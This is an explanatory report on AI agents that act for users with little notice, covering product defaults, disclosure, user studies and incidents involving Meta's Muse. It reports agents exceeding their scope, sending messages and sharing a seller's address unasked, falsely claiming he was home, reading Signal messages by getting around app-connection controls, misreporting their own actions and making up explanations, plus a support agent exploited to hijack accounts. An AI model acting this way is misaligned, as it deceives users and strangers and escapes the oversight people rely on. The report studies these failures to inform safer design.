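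Schroeder, a lawyer at the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), warns in EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" can suggest a duty to work in the user's best interest. People have some reason to think so, since lawyers and estate agents normally owe their clients that duty. In Schroeder's view, today's AI agents fall far short of it.

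British regulators have begun to consider a product's terms together with its other notices. When Muse reached the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) stated that the information consumers receive when they buy, sign up for and use a product must be clear and must not omit key details. The CMA had started talking to Meta weeks earlier, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer. According to Radar Digital, the CMA did not reveal which clauses Meta had changed and did not formally approve the product. The CMA wants companies to explain an agent's risks and limits, who is responsible when something goes wrong, and the consequences of giving the agent more access or autonomy. It also expects the terms to match how the service works.

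A company could easily breach this last requirement by accident. If it adds abilities to its agent every month, its terms, help pages and product may give different descriptions of what the agent can do.

### Four products compared

The table sets out what four products offer the user, drawing on the companies' own guides and announcements and on reports about them.

| Product | Before it can act | Where the user learns that it acts | What needs approval | Record | Undo |
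|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | On by default for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Premium subscribers | "Allow editing" menu in the Copilot pane | Ordinary edits need none. In Word, the user confirms edits to shared files that draw on her emails, files or meetings | Track Changes in Word, links to changes in Excel | Yes, within the file |
| Copilot's calendar feature in Outlook | On by default, but the user must select "Allow Actions" | The "Allow Actions" choice | The user allows actions and writes any standing rules | History page with an explanation of each action | The user can change her reply, but others may have seen it |
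| Muse | The user sets it up and chooses which services to connect | Meta's product description and the choice between reading and sending email | Emails, each purchase and other "sensitive" actions | Log of past and planned actions | Free returns on eligible purchases through Link, but no recall of an email once read |
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Someone must make the app available, and the user or workspace sets its permissions | Permission menu and approval cards | Depends on the level, from reading any data to almost nothing | Not covered in OpenAI's permissions guide | Depends on the app |

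For each of the four products, the company discloses somewhere that the software takes actions. Users of Outlook's calendar feature have to go through the disclosure before the first action, and Muse users can hardly avoid it. Users of Copilot in Word can start typing straight away without doing so.

The approval column is less reassuring because the entry for Muse depends on the word "sensitive" and the one for ChatGPT's third level on "low-risk". Google's Auto Browse in Chrome has the same weakness, since it asks for approval before "certain" sensitive actions. A company that uses such words decides which actions they cover, and it can change that later without changing the notice.

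On a speaker without a screen, Amazon's Alexa+ has to read any notice aloud, and few people would listen to a list of twelve permitted actions before asking for a taxi.

### A warning and a switch that starts off

Microsoft was far more cautious with Copilot Actions in Windows, an experimental feature that lets Copilot work with the apps and files on a person's computer. According to Microsoft's support page in November 2025, the setting that enables the feature was off by default, and only an administrator of the computer could turn it on. Microsoft warned that AI models can make things up and behave in unexpected ways, and that prompt injection could lead the agent to leak data or install malware. It advised people to turn the setting on only if they understood these risks.

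Five months later, the same company made editing the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint with no comparable warning. The two decisions may be consistent, because an agent that can install malware is more dangerous than one that rewrites a paragraph, and the user can undo the rewrite.

The Windows warning still drew criticism. Earlence Fernandes, a security researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told the technology site Ars Technica that people sometimes do not understand a permission prompt, or get used to clicking "yes". Another critic, Reed Mideke, thought that the warning mainly shifted liability to the user. The objection has merit because the warning gave people little to act on. Someone who reads that a document may contain hidden instructions still cannot see them, so she can only leave the feature off or turn it on and accept the risk.

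But the critics' argument applies mainly to people who turn the feature on. The agent cannot act on the computers of people who ignore the warning or never see it. When a feature is instead on by default with little notice, people who miss the notice get it without knowing.

Once an administrator turned the setting on, it applied to everyone who used that computer. On a family PC, a parent could read the warning and accept the risk, and a teenager who logged in later would have the setting on by default.

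### How much developers publish

Users can learn only what companies disclose. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented thirty prominent agents from public information and correspondence with the developers, and found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations and effects on society. For 25 of the agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. The researchers considered thirteen of the agents to have frontier levels of autonomy, and developers had published safety evaluations of agentic behaviour for only four of those.

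The index does not measure what users see on their screens. A company could publish a long safety report and still add an agent to a mail program without telling its users, or it could show them clear prompts without publishing any test results. Test results become relevant to a notice when it mentions risk. If a company has not tested how often its agent exceeds a request, or keeps the results to itself, users have to take a phrase such as "low-risk actions" on trust, since nobody outside the company can check it.

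### What a notice has to contain

To give users awareness of action, a notice must state what new things the software will do, and users must see it before the software first does them. One sentence is enough. The Copilot default falls short on placement more than on wording. Microsoft wrote the sentence but put it in a blog post and in messages to administrators, and gave users a menu instead.

To understand the scope of what she has delegated, the user also needs to know which accounts and data the agent can use, how much it can spend, what it will do without asking and what it will always ask about. None of the four products in the table gives her all of this in one place. Muse comes closest for purchases. Its rule is that every purchase needs approval, so she has no exceptions to remember. According to GeekRadar, one way of paying through Link uses a virtual card limited to the approved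 purchase, so the limit applies even if she has forgotten it. Outlook's standing rules are also easy to understand, because the user wrote them herself.

Companies can fairly object that nobody can list everything a general agent might do. A complete list would be too long to read and out of date within weeks. Vague words such as "sensitive" can also improve safety, because they let a system like Sentinel stop an action that nobody thought to list.

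A company can avoid both problems by committing to a short, fixed list of actions that the agent never takes without asking, such as spending money, sending messages, accepting contracts and sharing personal details with a new recipient. The agent could still stop for other reasons. The user would have to remember only four things, and she could tell when the agent had broken the rule.

For Tom's mail program, a notice might read: "From today, 'answer' sends your reply as well as writing it. It can also accept meetings in your calendar. It will always ask before it attaches a file or writes to someone new." If Tom had read this above the box when he first typed "answer Dana" after the update, he would have learned in about ten seconds that the program had a new feature that could send his replies and accept meetings in his calendar.

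## Do users understand that they are delegating?

Even a clear notice works only if people end up knowing what the software does. No published study appears to have tested whether ordinary users know what an agentic feature does when it is on by default. Polls have asked thousands of people whether they recognise AI in everyday products, which is evidence about awareness of the AI's presence. Evidence about awareness of its actions and their scope comes from much smaller studies, in which almost all participants knew they were using an agent.

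### Recognising AI in everyday products

In late 2024 the polling company Gallup (2025) asked 3,975 US adults what they had used in the past week. Only 36% said they had used a product with AI in it, but 99% reported using at least one of six common products that Gallup counted as AI-enabled. beSpacific's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, a repost of a news story, lists navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps and streaming services among the six. Gallup concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI products without knowing it.

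This finding depends heavily on what counts as AI. The survey defined it as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", according to Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025). A weather app may fit that definition, but many people would not call it AI. A driver who has never thought of her navigation app as AI may still know that it picks her route and changes it when traffic builds up. Gallup would count her as unaware, although she knows what she has delegated. Someone else may know that Copilot is AI but not know that it now edits documents.

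The Pew Research Center, another US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults more recently, in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). When Pew asked respondents for "just your impression" of how often they interact with AI, 36% said several times a day or more, up from 28% in December 2022. About a third said less often than several times a week.

Pew also asked whether people ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Six in ten said yes, three in ten said no and one in ten were not sure. The unsure answers are some evidence that people may not notice when AI is present, because these summaries are prominent on a page that people use constantly.

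In Pew's survey, only 4% of people with a thermostat were unsure whether it used AI, and the figure for doorbells was the same. But Pew had first explained what AI does in such a device and named some models that have it, which is more help than most owners get. This kind of survey also can't identify people who are confidently wrong, such as someone who answers "no" but has a doorbell that recognises faces.

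Pew also asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Of those asked, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 2% virtual assistants. Fewer than one in 200 named AI agents. Many of the others may well have heard of agents, but the answers suggest that more people will expect a button labelled "AI" to open a chatbot than to start an agent that acts for them.

The Pew Research Center had tested recognition more directly in December 2022, with a quiz. Given a list of a fitness tracker, a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter, 68% of Americans correctly chose the fitness tracker as the product that uses AI. Similar shares recognised AI in customer service chatbots (65%), shopping recommendations (64%) and security cameras that identify faces (62%). *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, Pew's summary, reports that fewer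 people got all six questions right. A quiz is a better test than asking people about their own habits, but this one is nearly four years old, and the products in these questions mostly recognise, recommend or answer rather than act on a user's behalf.

App reviews are weaker evidence. Kraishan (2026), in *The AI Invisibility Effect*, searched about 1.48 million reviews of 422 mobile apps for 74 terms such as "machine learning" and "smart reply". Nearly half of the apps had AI features, but only 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI. Kraishan infers that AI features often go unnoticed, but reviewers may equally have noticed them and written about other things. The average of 3,518 reviews per app also seems inconsistent with the stated limit of 1,000.

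### An assistant built into a browser

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a feature in familiar software. Its 20 participants, recruited through a university, used the version of Copilot built into Microsoft's Edge browser. They had used other AI assistants but not this one. They looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out, thinking aloud as they went.

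The study could not measure whether people knew Copilot was there, because an interviewer began by opening the browser and demonstrating it. It also could not measure whether they knew when Copilot was acting for them, since Copilot only answered questions and found information. But it shows how people form ideas about a built-in assistant, and three of its findings help explain how people might delegate without knowing it.

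None of the participants mentioned learning from AI companies' published guidance. They learned their methods by trial and error, from friends and from social media, and often held conflicting theories about what worked. If this is typical, the help pages and release notes that describe agentic features reach few of the people who need them.

Participants also tended to blame themselves when Copilot returned the wrong thing, assuming that a better request would have worked. If an update causes a strange result, people who think this way may reword their request without wondering whether the software has changed.

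Finally, many believed that Copilot would give the same answer if asked the same question later, as long as its sources had not changed. Tom relied on a similar belief when he typed "answer Dana" into his mail program after the update and waited for a draft.

### Missing an action while watching for it

People who know an agent is acting for them can still miss what it does. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent operate websites for them. They paid close attention, but seven missed quick steps, such as the agent adding an item to a shopping cart, and could not accurately recall what the agent had done. Many also lost track of whether the agent was running, stopped or waiting for them.

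Reading the agent's own account did not always help. When one participant asked for a large latte, the agent put a medium one in the cart but wrote in its reasoning that it had added a large.

False accounts of this kind are common among the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected from Reddit. They searched roughly 163,000 posts, found 4,367 that described at least one failure of delegation, and sorted the 6,623 failures in those posts into 23 types. In 679 of the failures, about a tenth, the agent misreported its own actions, for example by saying it had updated a file it had not touched. A user who relies on such a report will be wrong about what the agent did, even if she reads it carefully.

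Screen-reader users face a further difficulty because they depend on software to tell them what has changed on the screen. The participants in *Morae* (2025), none of whom had used such an agent before, thought an agent supported them better than a screen reader alone, because it handled repetitive steps and let them concentrate on important decisions. But they were only partly aware of what it did automatically, and the researchers often saw it go ahead when the user's preference was unclear. The people who benefit most from an agentic feature may therefore be among those who have the most trouble checking it.

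People with technical knowledge have this problem too. Pochampally and colleagues surveyed 64 students, most of them in computer science, and 98% were at least moderately familiar with tools such as ChatGPT. Yet 11% were not sure whether they had ever used an AI system that takes actions across files and websites. Later, 20 of the students had an agent plan a two-day schedule. Eight of them liked the schedule but expressed surprise that the agent had also saved a file on the computer, since nobody had told them about it.

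Professionals are more confident, perhaps too confident. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood how their agents behave, yet 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed to do. At least a third of respondents must therefore have both believed this and had these doubts.

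Users can understand an agent well enough to distrust what it reports. But the interviews suggest that "understanding" often meant understanding only the part of the agent's work that users could see. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood the agent only partly or not at all, and several could follow its output without knowing how it chose its actions or used their data.

### Regret over a well-written email

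Pochampally and colleagues also had the 20 students carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The researchers supplied invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Knew what it would do | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
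| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Their reaction is delegation regret, because they objected to the sending and not to the writing, which most thought was adequate or good. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review first.

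The students' regret is stronger evidence about what people want than about what they know. They understood that the agent had sent the email. They gave this task the lowest ratings for how well they knew beforehand what the agent would do, but the differences between tasks were not statistically significant.

Pochampally and colleagues say trust dropped because an email reaches another person and cannot be taken back. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the agent only recommended a file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways. The email also scored lowest for success, so its quality may explain part of the drop in trust.

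The result still matters for features that act by default. If people who ask an agent to send an email want to see it first, people who expect only a draft have at least as much reason to want the same. But they won't know to ask for a preview until they discover that the program sends the email itself.

Who starts the delegation may also affect how people feel about it. Pochampally and colleagues cite research by Adam and others that compared tasks users handed over with tasks the system took on by itself. People felt more in control and more satisfied when they had started the delegation. When the system started it, they sometimes showed reactance, the resistance people feel when something seems to limit their freedom to choose.

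A default-on feature does not clearly belong to either side of this comparison. Tom started the reply by typing "answer Dana", but the update had changed that from a request for a draft into an instruction to send. He might resent the change once he found out, but he could not object to it before then, so an absence of complaints is weak evidence that users accept it.

The students still strongly agreed that OpenClaw had potential for ordinary users (4.70 out of 5) and said they would use it with the right safeguards (4.45). None of the 20 ruled out using it, although nine would have kept it to low-risk personal tasks.

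### How far an agent may go

Scope is the hardest of the three kinds of awareness to study, because users often discover where they would have drawn the line only after an agent has crossed it. The Reddit posts contain many such discoveries. Mittal and colleagues put 15.7% of the failures in a group about the limits of the agent's authority. This group includes 81 complaints that the agent asked for permission too often. Without those, 956 failures remain, or 14.4% of the total:

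- In 498 cases, the agent did work outside the task.
- In 276, it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking.
- In 88, it got around a security control.
- In 52, it went beyond its role, for example by rewriting a text when the user had wanted only advice.
- In 42, it handed work to other agents in ways the user had not authorised, such as giving them too much access.

These figures come from complaints, so they do not measure how often agents exceed their authority. Most of the posts came from forums about coding or running AI models at home. The software that sorted the posts was rarely wrong when it identified a failure, but missed about a third of the failures human readers found.

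Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents about such failures in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 types, and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants expected the more serious types to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. They considered it both serious and hard to notice when an agent took a consequential step without asking or got around a security control.

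The participants rated how noticeable each type of failure would be, but nobody tested whether they would notice it. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did those who only thought it plausible, but this may be misleading because people can report only the failures they noticed.

A survey that simply asks people whether their software has ever done something they did not authorise will probably miss many cases of unknowing delegation. Before the 73 participants in the scenario survey read any scenarios, they had to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of delegation, and together they covered 14 of the 23 types. After they read the scenarios, each of the 23 types was recognised from experience by at least one participant.

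An agent can do more than the user meant while staying within the access the user gave it. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that they gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent had added extra files and changed the README, which introduces a project to readers. Both users had knowingly granted the permission but misjudged what the agent would do with it.

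*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) attributes such misjudgements partly to product design. Its researchers watched 31 people try out two agents and identified five obstacles. One was that people misunderstood how the agent worked, which the researchers link to the agent not showing its plans and boundaries. Another was that people trusted the agent too early, including with passwords and real-world actions.

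People may not notice how many decisions they have left to an AI model, even when they are pleased with the result. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes a tool that shows users which decisions a model made while they worked together. Several participants were surprised by how much the model had decided without their instructions. One agreed with the finished work but realised they had not made the small decisions behind it.

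### Limits that people say they would set

People can name limits when asked in advance, and some of those limits are strict. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information. Some people who would refuse a new agent this access may already have an agent with it in their mail program, because nobody asked their permission.

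People are less strict when software asks them for permission. In the same survey, 70.1% said that they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said that they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% approve them by default. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Approval fatigue may explain some of this, but a click on "allow" is still poor evidence that someone understood the scope of what they allowed.

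A permission menu is too coarse to express the limits on what an agent may disclose. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed 169 people messages that revealed private information in 60 everyday scenarios. Each person saw ten scenarios, each with nine versions of the message that varied in how much detail they gave and how clearly they identified the person concerned. Some judged the messages as the sender, some as the recipient and some as the person whose information it was. A human sent the message in half of the conditions, and an AI agent sent it in the other half.

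One participant imagined a friend's agent telling a mutual friend about the participant's recent traumatic experience. The participant accepted the agent sharing general versions but not detailed ones. A setting that only allows or forbids an agent to "share information" could not capture that preference, and the participant was not the agent's user.

Across the scenarios, people tolerated less identifying information when an agent shared it. But when a message concerned someone other than the sender, recipients were more willing to accept a detailed but anonymous version from an agent. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the researchers had chosen ones that broke ordinary privacy norms, so the results may not carry over to routine email. They do suggest that knowing an agent is involved changes what people will accept. A user who believes she is only getting a draft has no reason to apply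 the limits she would set for an agent that sends messages.

### People who knew they were using an agent

The main weakness of this evidence is that the participants already knew about the agent. Researchers had either told them about it or recruited them because they used one. Many were also young or technically skilled. Pochampally and colleagues studied undergraduates in computer science, Salerno and colleagues studied software practitioners, and 45% of the experienced users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues worked in software engineering. These groups differ from occasional users of familiar software, such as someone who opens Word twice a month to write a letter.

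Research on features that are switched on by default does not show whether users understand them. *Imposing AI* (2025) catalogues ways companies push AI features on people, including by switching them on by default. In Notion, a program for notes and databases, each new database came with an AI summary field that users could "ignore" but not delete in the ordinary way. The researchers examined the interfaces but not what users understood about them. Microsoft's satisfaction figures for Copilot do not measure understanding either, because they cover use and approval.

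If people watching an agent miss some of its actions, and practitioners misjudge what an agent will do with access they deliberately gave it, then users who don't know they are delegating will probably make the same mistakes. This inference is tentative, and it is strongest for actions that happen out of sight, such as accepting an invitation or sharing an address with a restaurant.

The inference is weaker for Copilot's edits in Word. The agents in these studies moved quickly between websites, files and messages, whereas Copilot changes a document that the user has open and probably knows well. Users may not know before the first edit that Copilot can change their document, but many will notice a rewritten paragraph at once and learn it then.

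This evidence does not show what percentage of users delegate unknowingly. In Gallup's survey, 64% of Americans did not report using AI, but that figure does not measure unknowing delegation, because most of the products on Gallup's list do not act for anyone in the sense relevant here. The regret of 20 students over one email also does not show how many users of a mail program would object to the same thing.

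A company could measure what share of users understand that they are delegating by asking them, just before their first request, what they expect the software to do. The list of possible answers should include actions that the feature cannot take, as Pew's quiz included a thermometer, so that a user who ticks everything does not look well informed. The company would also need to ask a randomly chosen group who did not yet have the feature, so that it could tell people who had noticed the change from people who had always assumed that the software could act.

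## What happens when an agent does more than its user knew, and what would have stopped it?

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let the AI agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and said that Robb was at home when he was out. Robb knew that Muse would act for him, but he did not know how much he had allowed it to do.

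### The keyboard sale

Robb had seen Muse's plush mascot on Instagram and wanted to know whether Muse could spare him some haggling. He told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, that he went into it "like a guinea pig". According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, he gave Muse his building's address as the pickup location and asked it to handle inquiries. He chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse reply to buyers without his approval each time.

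Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, tells the story from the buyer's side. On a Saturday, a man named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still for sale and immediately got the reply "Yep still available!" They agreed on a price, and Usman received the address. Several hours later he set off with his wife and daughter.

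*Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives times taken from Muse's report to Robb. Usman reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse answered from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down, and at 9:38 Usman left and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized to Usman in Robb's name, saying Robb had "got tied up".

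Muse told Robb about all this late that night, and he instructed it never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. The first message Robb wrote himself reached Usman a day later. Until then, Usman believed he had been talking to Robb. He had little reason to suspect otherwise, although Facebook had announced automatic AI replies for Marketplace sellers in March (Gülen, 2026, *Facebook adds Meta AI auto-replies to Marketplace messages*).

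David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, contacted Robb to investigate. Singleton wrote publicly that in similar reports, Meta had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Singleton later said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes. Robb said he had learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing his address. He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. Robb also said Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

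Meta and Robb can both be right, because the software stayed within the permission as Meta had built it, but that permission was much wider than Robb thought. "Allow Always" covered one kind of action, sending a Marketplace message, but a message can say that a keyboard is available or invite a stranger to the seller's building. Robb knew that the agent was present and could act, but didn't know the scope of the permission.

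The reply "Yep I'm here!" is a slightly different failure. Robb had allowed Muse to answer buyers, so the reply was closer to a mistake in a task he had delegated. It caused harm because Muse had already arranged the visit.

### A reminder from an app she had not connected

In November Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things the AI agent Muse had done without being asked. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, describes an employee whose personal phone had Muse on it. Muse reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she had not given Muse access to other apps and did not recall being asked to. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

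Reuters repeated the test with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. Muse read Signal messages through the notification permission on an Android phone, and through screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities on a Mac. On both devices, it bypassed the "Connector" tool, where users choose which apps to link, so it could read apps that were not on the list of connected apps. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) points out that the tests do not show Muse breaking Signal's encryption, since it read what the phone displayed.

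Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. This is hard to reconcile with a permission that is on by default. One possible explanation is that the employee accepted a request for notifications while setting up Muse, without being told that this would let Muse read Signal. Her case is closer to unknowing delegation than Robb's is, because she didn't know she had given this access.

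Some of the other posts may describe things that never happened. An employee who was chatting with Muse about fishing weather received two bank balances that were not his. Reuters could not establish whether they belonged to someone else or whether Muse had made them up. In early November, a member of Meta's AI team said that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions and that it appeared to invent messages in response, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026). Another employee said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If that post is accurate, either Meta's promised check on purchases failed or the employee approved the booking without realising it.

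### The disputed messages on a Mac

In September, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., accused Muse of reading private chats from the Messages app on his Mac without permission. Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, said the company did not believe Muse had done this without Aten's consent.

In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026), a Mac software developer, describes testing whether a program could read a user's Messages chats without permission. He added code to his own program that tried to open the database where the chats are stored. The operating system blocked it because opening that file requires a permission called Full Disk Access. He then tried to get in through a second program that might already have the permission, and the Mac displayed another request that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably does not read the database without permission.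 He also noted that Muse's first explanation to Aten, that it had read his notifications, was made up.

Seven weeks later, Reuters testers found a route that Reece had not tried: a program that can take screenshots and use the accessibility tools may be able to read messages from the screen without opening the database. This weakens Reece's conclusion but does not prove Aten right, because the testers asked Muse to read the messages, and the messages were in Signal, not Messages. In the week of the Reuters report, Apple restricted the accessibility route in its operating system and added permissions specifically for agents.

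Nobody has publicly established which permissions were active on Aten's Mac at the time, which route Muse took, or whether Aten had granted the access without understanding what it allowed. Reece thought this would be very hard to reconstruct afterwards. Muse's own explanation could not settle these questions, though a record made by the operating system at the time might have done so.

### An agent that the account owners never used

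An agent can also affect people who have not given it a task. In March 2026, Meta announced AI customer support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts. By June, hackers claimed to have taken over well-known Instagram accounts by asking the support agent to change the accounts' email addresses, according to Techdirt's *Whoops* (2026), which relays a report by the news site 404 Media. The claims coincided with takeovers of the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

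If the hackers' account is right, owners could lose their accounts without having used the support agent or even heard of it. The owners had not delegated anything to the agent, which acted for Meta, and the case involved attackers. But Meta had added an agent with power over users' accounts to a familiar product, Instagram, and owners could not use their own settings to control what it did for a stranger.

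It is hard to find well-documented cases in which a default-on feature of a mail program or word processor did serious harm. The main reason may be that companies have mostly limited such defaults to edits that people can undo. Another is that people can't report an agent they don't know about. Someone who finds an unexpected meeting in their calendar might assume they clicked "accept" by accident.

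### Why the incidents do not give a rate

Estimating how often agents exceed what their users meant requires the number of such incidents and the number of tasks the agents carried out, and neither is public. Paul reports that Muse has been downloaded more than 10 million times and that around a quarter of the people who set up an account return each day. If most downloads led to an account, roughly 2.5 million people use it daily, and two dozen bad experiences would be a tiny share. But the posts came from Meta employees, who are a small fraction of Muse's users, and Reuters may not have seen all the posts. Employees are also more likely than customers to notice a problem and know where to report it. The cases show that these failures can happen and help identify which controls would have prevented them.

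### Seven controls and three cases

Users and companies have seven main ways to limit what an agent does. The table shows whether each would have prevented the harm in three of the Muse cases.

| Control | What the user must know beforehand | Keyboard sale | Signal messages | Airbnb booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Nothing, if it appears automatically | Yes, the address would have been visible | No, reading a message produces nothing to preview | Yes, if it showed the cancellation terms |
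| Confirmation prompt | Nothing, if it appears automatically | Yes, if "Allow Always" had not covered visits | Only if it covered reading | Yes, if it worked |
| Spending or recipient limit | That the agent can spend or write to people, unless the company sets the limit | Only the low price | No | Only if the stay cost more than the limit |
| Separate permissions | What each permission covers | Yes, if sharing the address had its own | Yes, if access to notifications started off | Yes, if booking had its own |
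| Activity log | That there is a log | No, too late | No, but it might have revealed the access | No, too late |
| Undo | That something has happened | No | No | No, the stay was non-refundable |
| Off switch | That the agent is there and what it is doing | Only if used beforehand | Only if used beforehand | Only if used beforehand |

A preview shows the user the finished message or order before the agent sends it. She has to judge only what is in front of her, which is much easier than predicting what an agent might do. But a preview shows only what goes out, so an agent can read too much for weeks before anything appears on the screen.

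When people shop with Muse inside WhatsApp, it can buy through several routes, such as filling in the shop's web form or paying through Stripe, and each route has its own Allow or Deny choice, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. Someone who refuses every route can still finish the purchase on the shop's website, so she can reject the agent's method without giving up on what she wanted. In their study of software practitioners, Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend letting people refuse one action without ruling out a whole approach, and the reverse.

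The timing of a prompt also matters. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task instead of only at the end. For the keyboard, the useful moment for a prompt was after Usman made his offer and before Muse sent the address. A prompt when Usman was already standing outside would have saved him some waiting but not the journey.

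Limits on an agent work even while the user is away, which is when agents are most useful. If Robb had set a minimum price, Muse could not have accepted a low offer, but a buyer who paid in full would still have received the address. A rule that an agent may write only to people in the user's address book suits email but is useless on Marketplace, where nearly every buyer is a stranger.

Whether a limit works also depends on what enforces it. By Robb's account in Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, he told Muse to stop sharing his address after the failed sale, but when he tested the instruction with friends, Muse shared it again. An instruction typed into a chat is more text for the AI model to interpret, and the model may not follow it. Software around the model can enforce the limit by blocking any message that contains the address, whatever the model produces.

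Firm rules help only if they are the right rules. Yan's experiment simulated a day of an agent's work and compared three methods: approving each action, having an AI model review the actions, and having users write policies about consequences in advance. The policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. This is surprising, since people can take their time when writing policies. One plausible reason is that people write rules for the problems they can imagine. Robb, for example, did not imagine that permission to answer questions included permission to invite a buyer over.

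Separate permissions let a user authorize each kind of action individually. For a Marketplace sale, the actions might be answering questions, accepting offers and sharing an address. That division would have matched what Robb thought he had agreed to. But each new permission makes the menu longer, and products often don't offer such detailed choices. Salerno and colleagues cite Michael and Roesner's comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and letting an AI model decide, with little insight into how it did so.

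The software that carries out an agent's actions should also write the log, so that the record does not depend on the model's account. Robb and Aten both first learned what had happened from Muse, the agent whose actions were in question. Muse told Robb "I never asked for consent", which was at best incomplete, since he had chosen "Allow Always", and it gave Aten an explanation that it had made up.

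Turning an agent off stops future actions but does not take back the data it has already received. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card can read its entire transaction history within a second, and that there is "no taking back" data the agent has seen. OpenAI's similar "always on" agents, called dots, can work inside ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Users can stop dots and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but this does not automatically delete what the agent received earlier.

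### How many prompts a day?

Prompts and previews might have prevented the sale and the booking, but an agent that asks about everything can cause approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues cite research on security warnings in which people paid less attention the more often they saw them. Meta, Google and OpenAI do not appear to have published how often users accept their agents' prompts. The closest evidence is Yan's experiment, in which people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

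Approval prompts add up quickly. The table below gives a rough count for one fairly busy day, based on a plausible number of steps for each task. Under the stricter rule, the agent asks before every step, including reading, while under the looser rule it asks only before steps that are irreversible or visible to other people.

| Task | Steps | Ask every time | Ask only if irreversible or visible to others |
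|---|---|---|---|
| Answer six emails | For each: read it, check the calendar, draft a reply, send it | 24 | 6 |
| Arrange one meeting | Check three calendars, create the event, send the invitations | 5 | 1 |
| Reorder groceries | Open the last order, replace two items, fill the basket, choose a delivery slot, pay | 6 | 1 |
| Revise a private report | Open it, make five edits, save it | 7 | 0 |
| Book a restaurant | Search, check the calendar, look at two restaurants, submit the booking, note it in the calendar | 6 | 1 |
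| Sell a keyboard | Read and answer two messages from each of three buyers, accept an offer, send the address | 14 | 8 |
| Total | | 62 | 17 |

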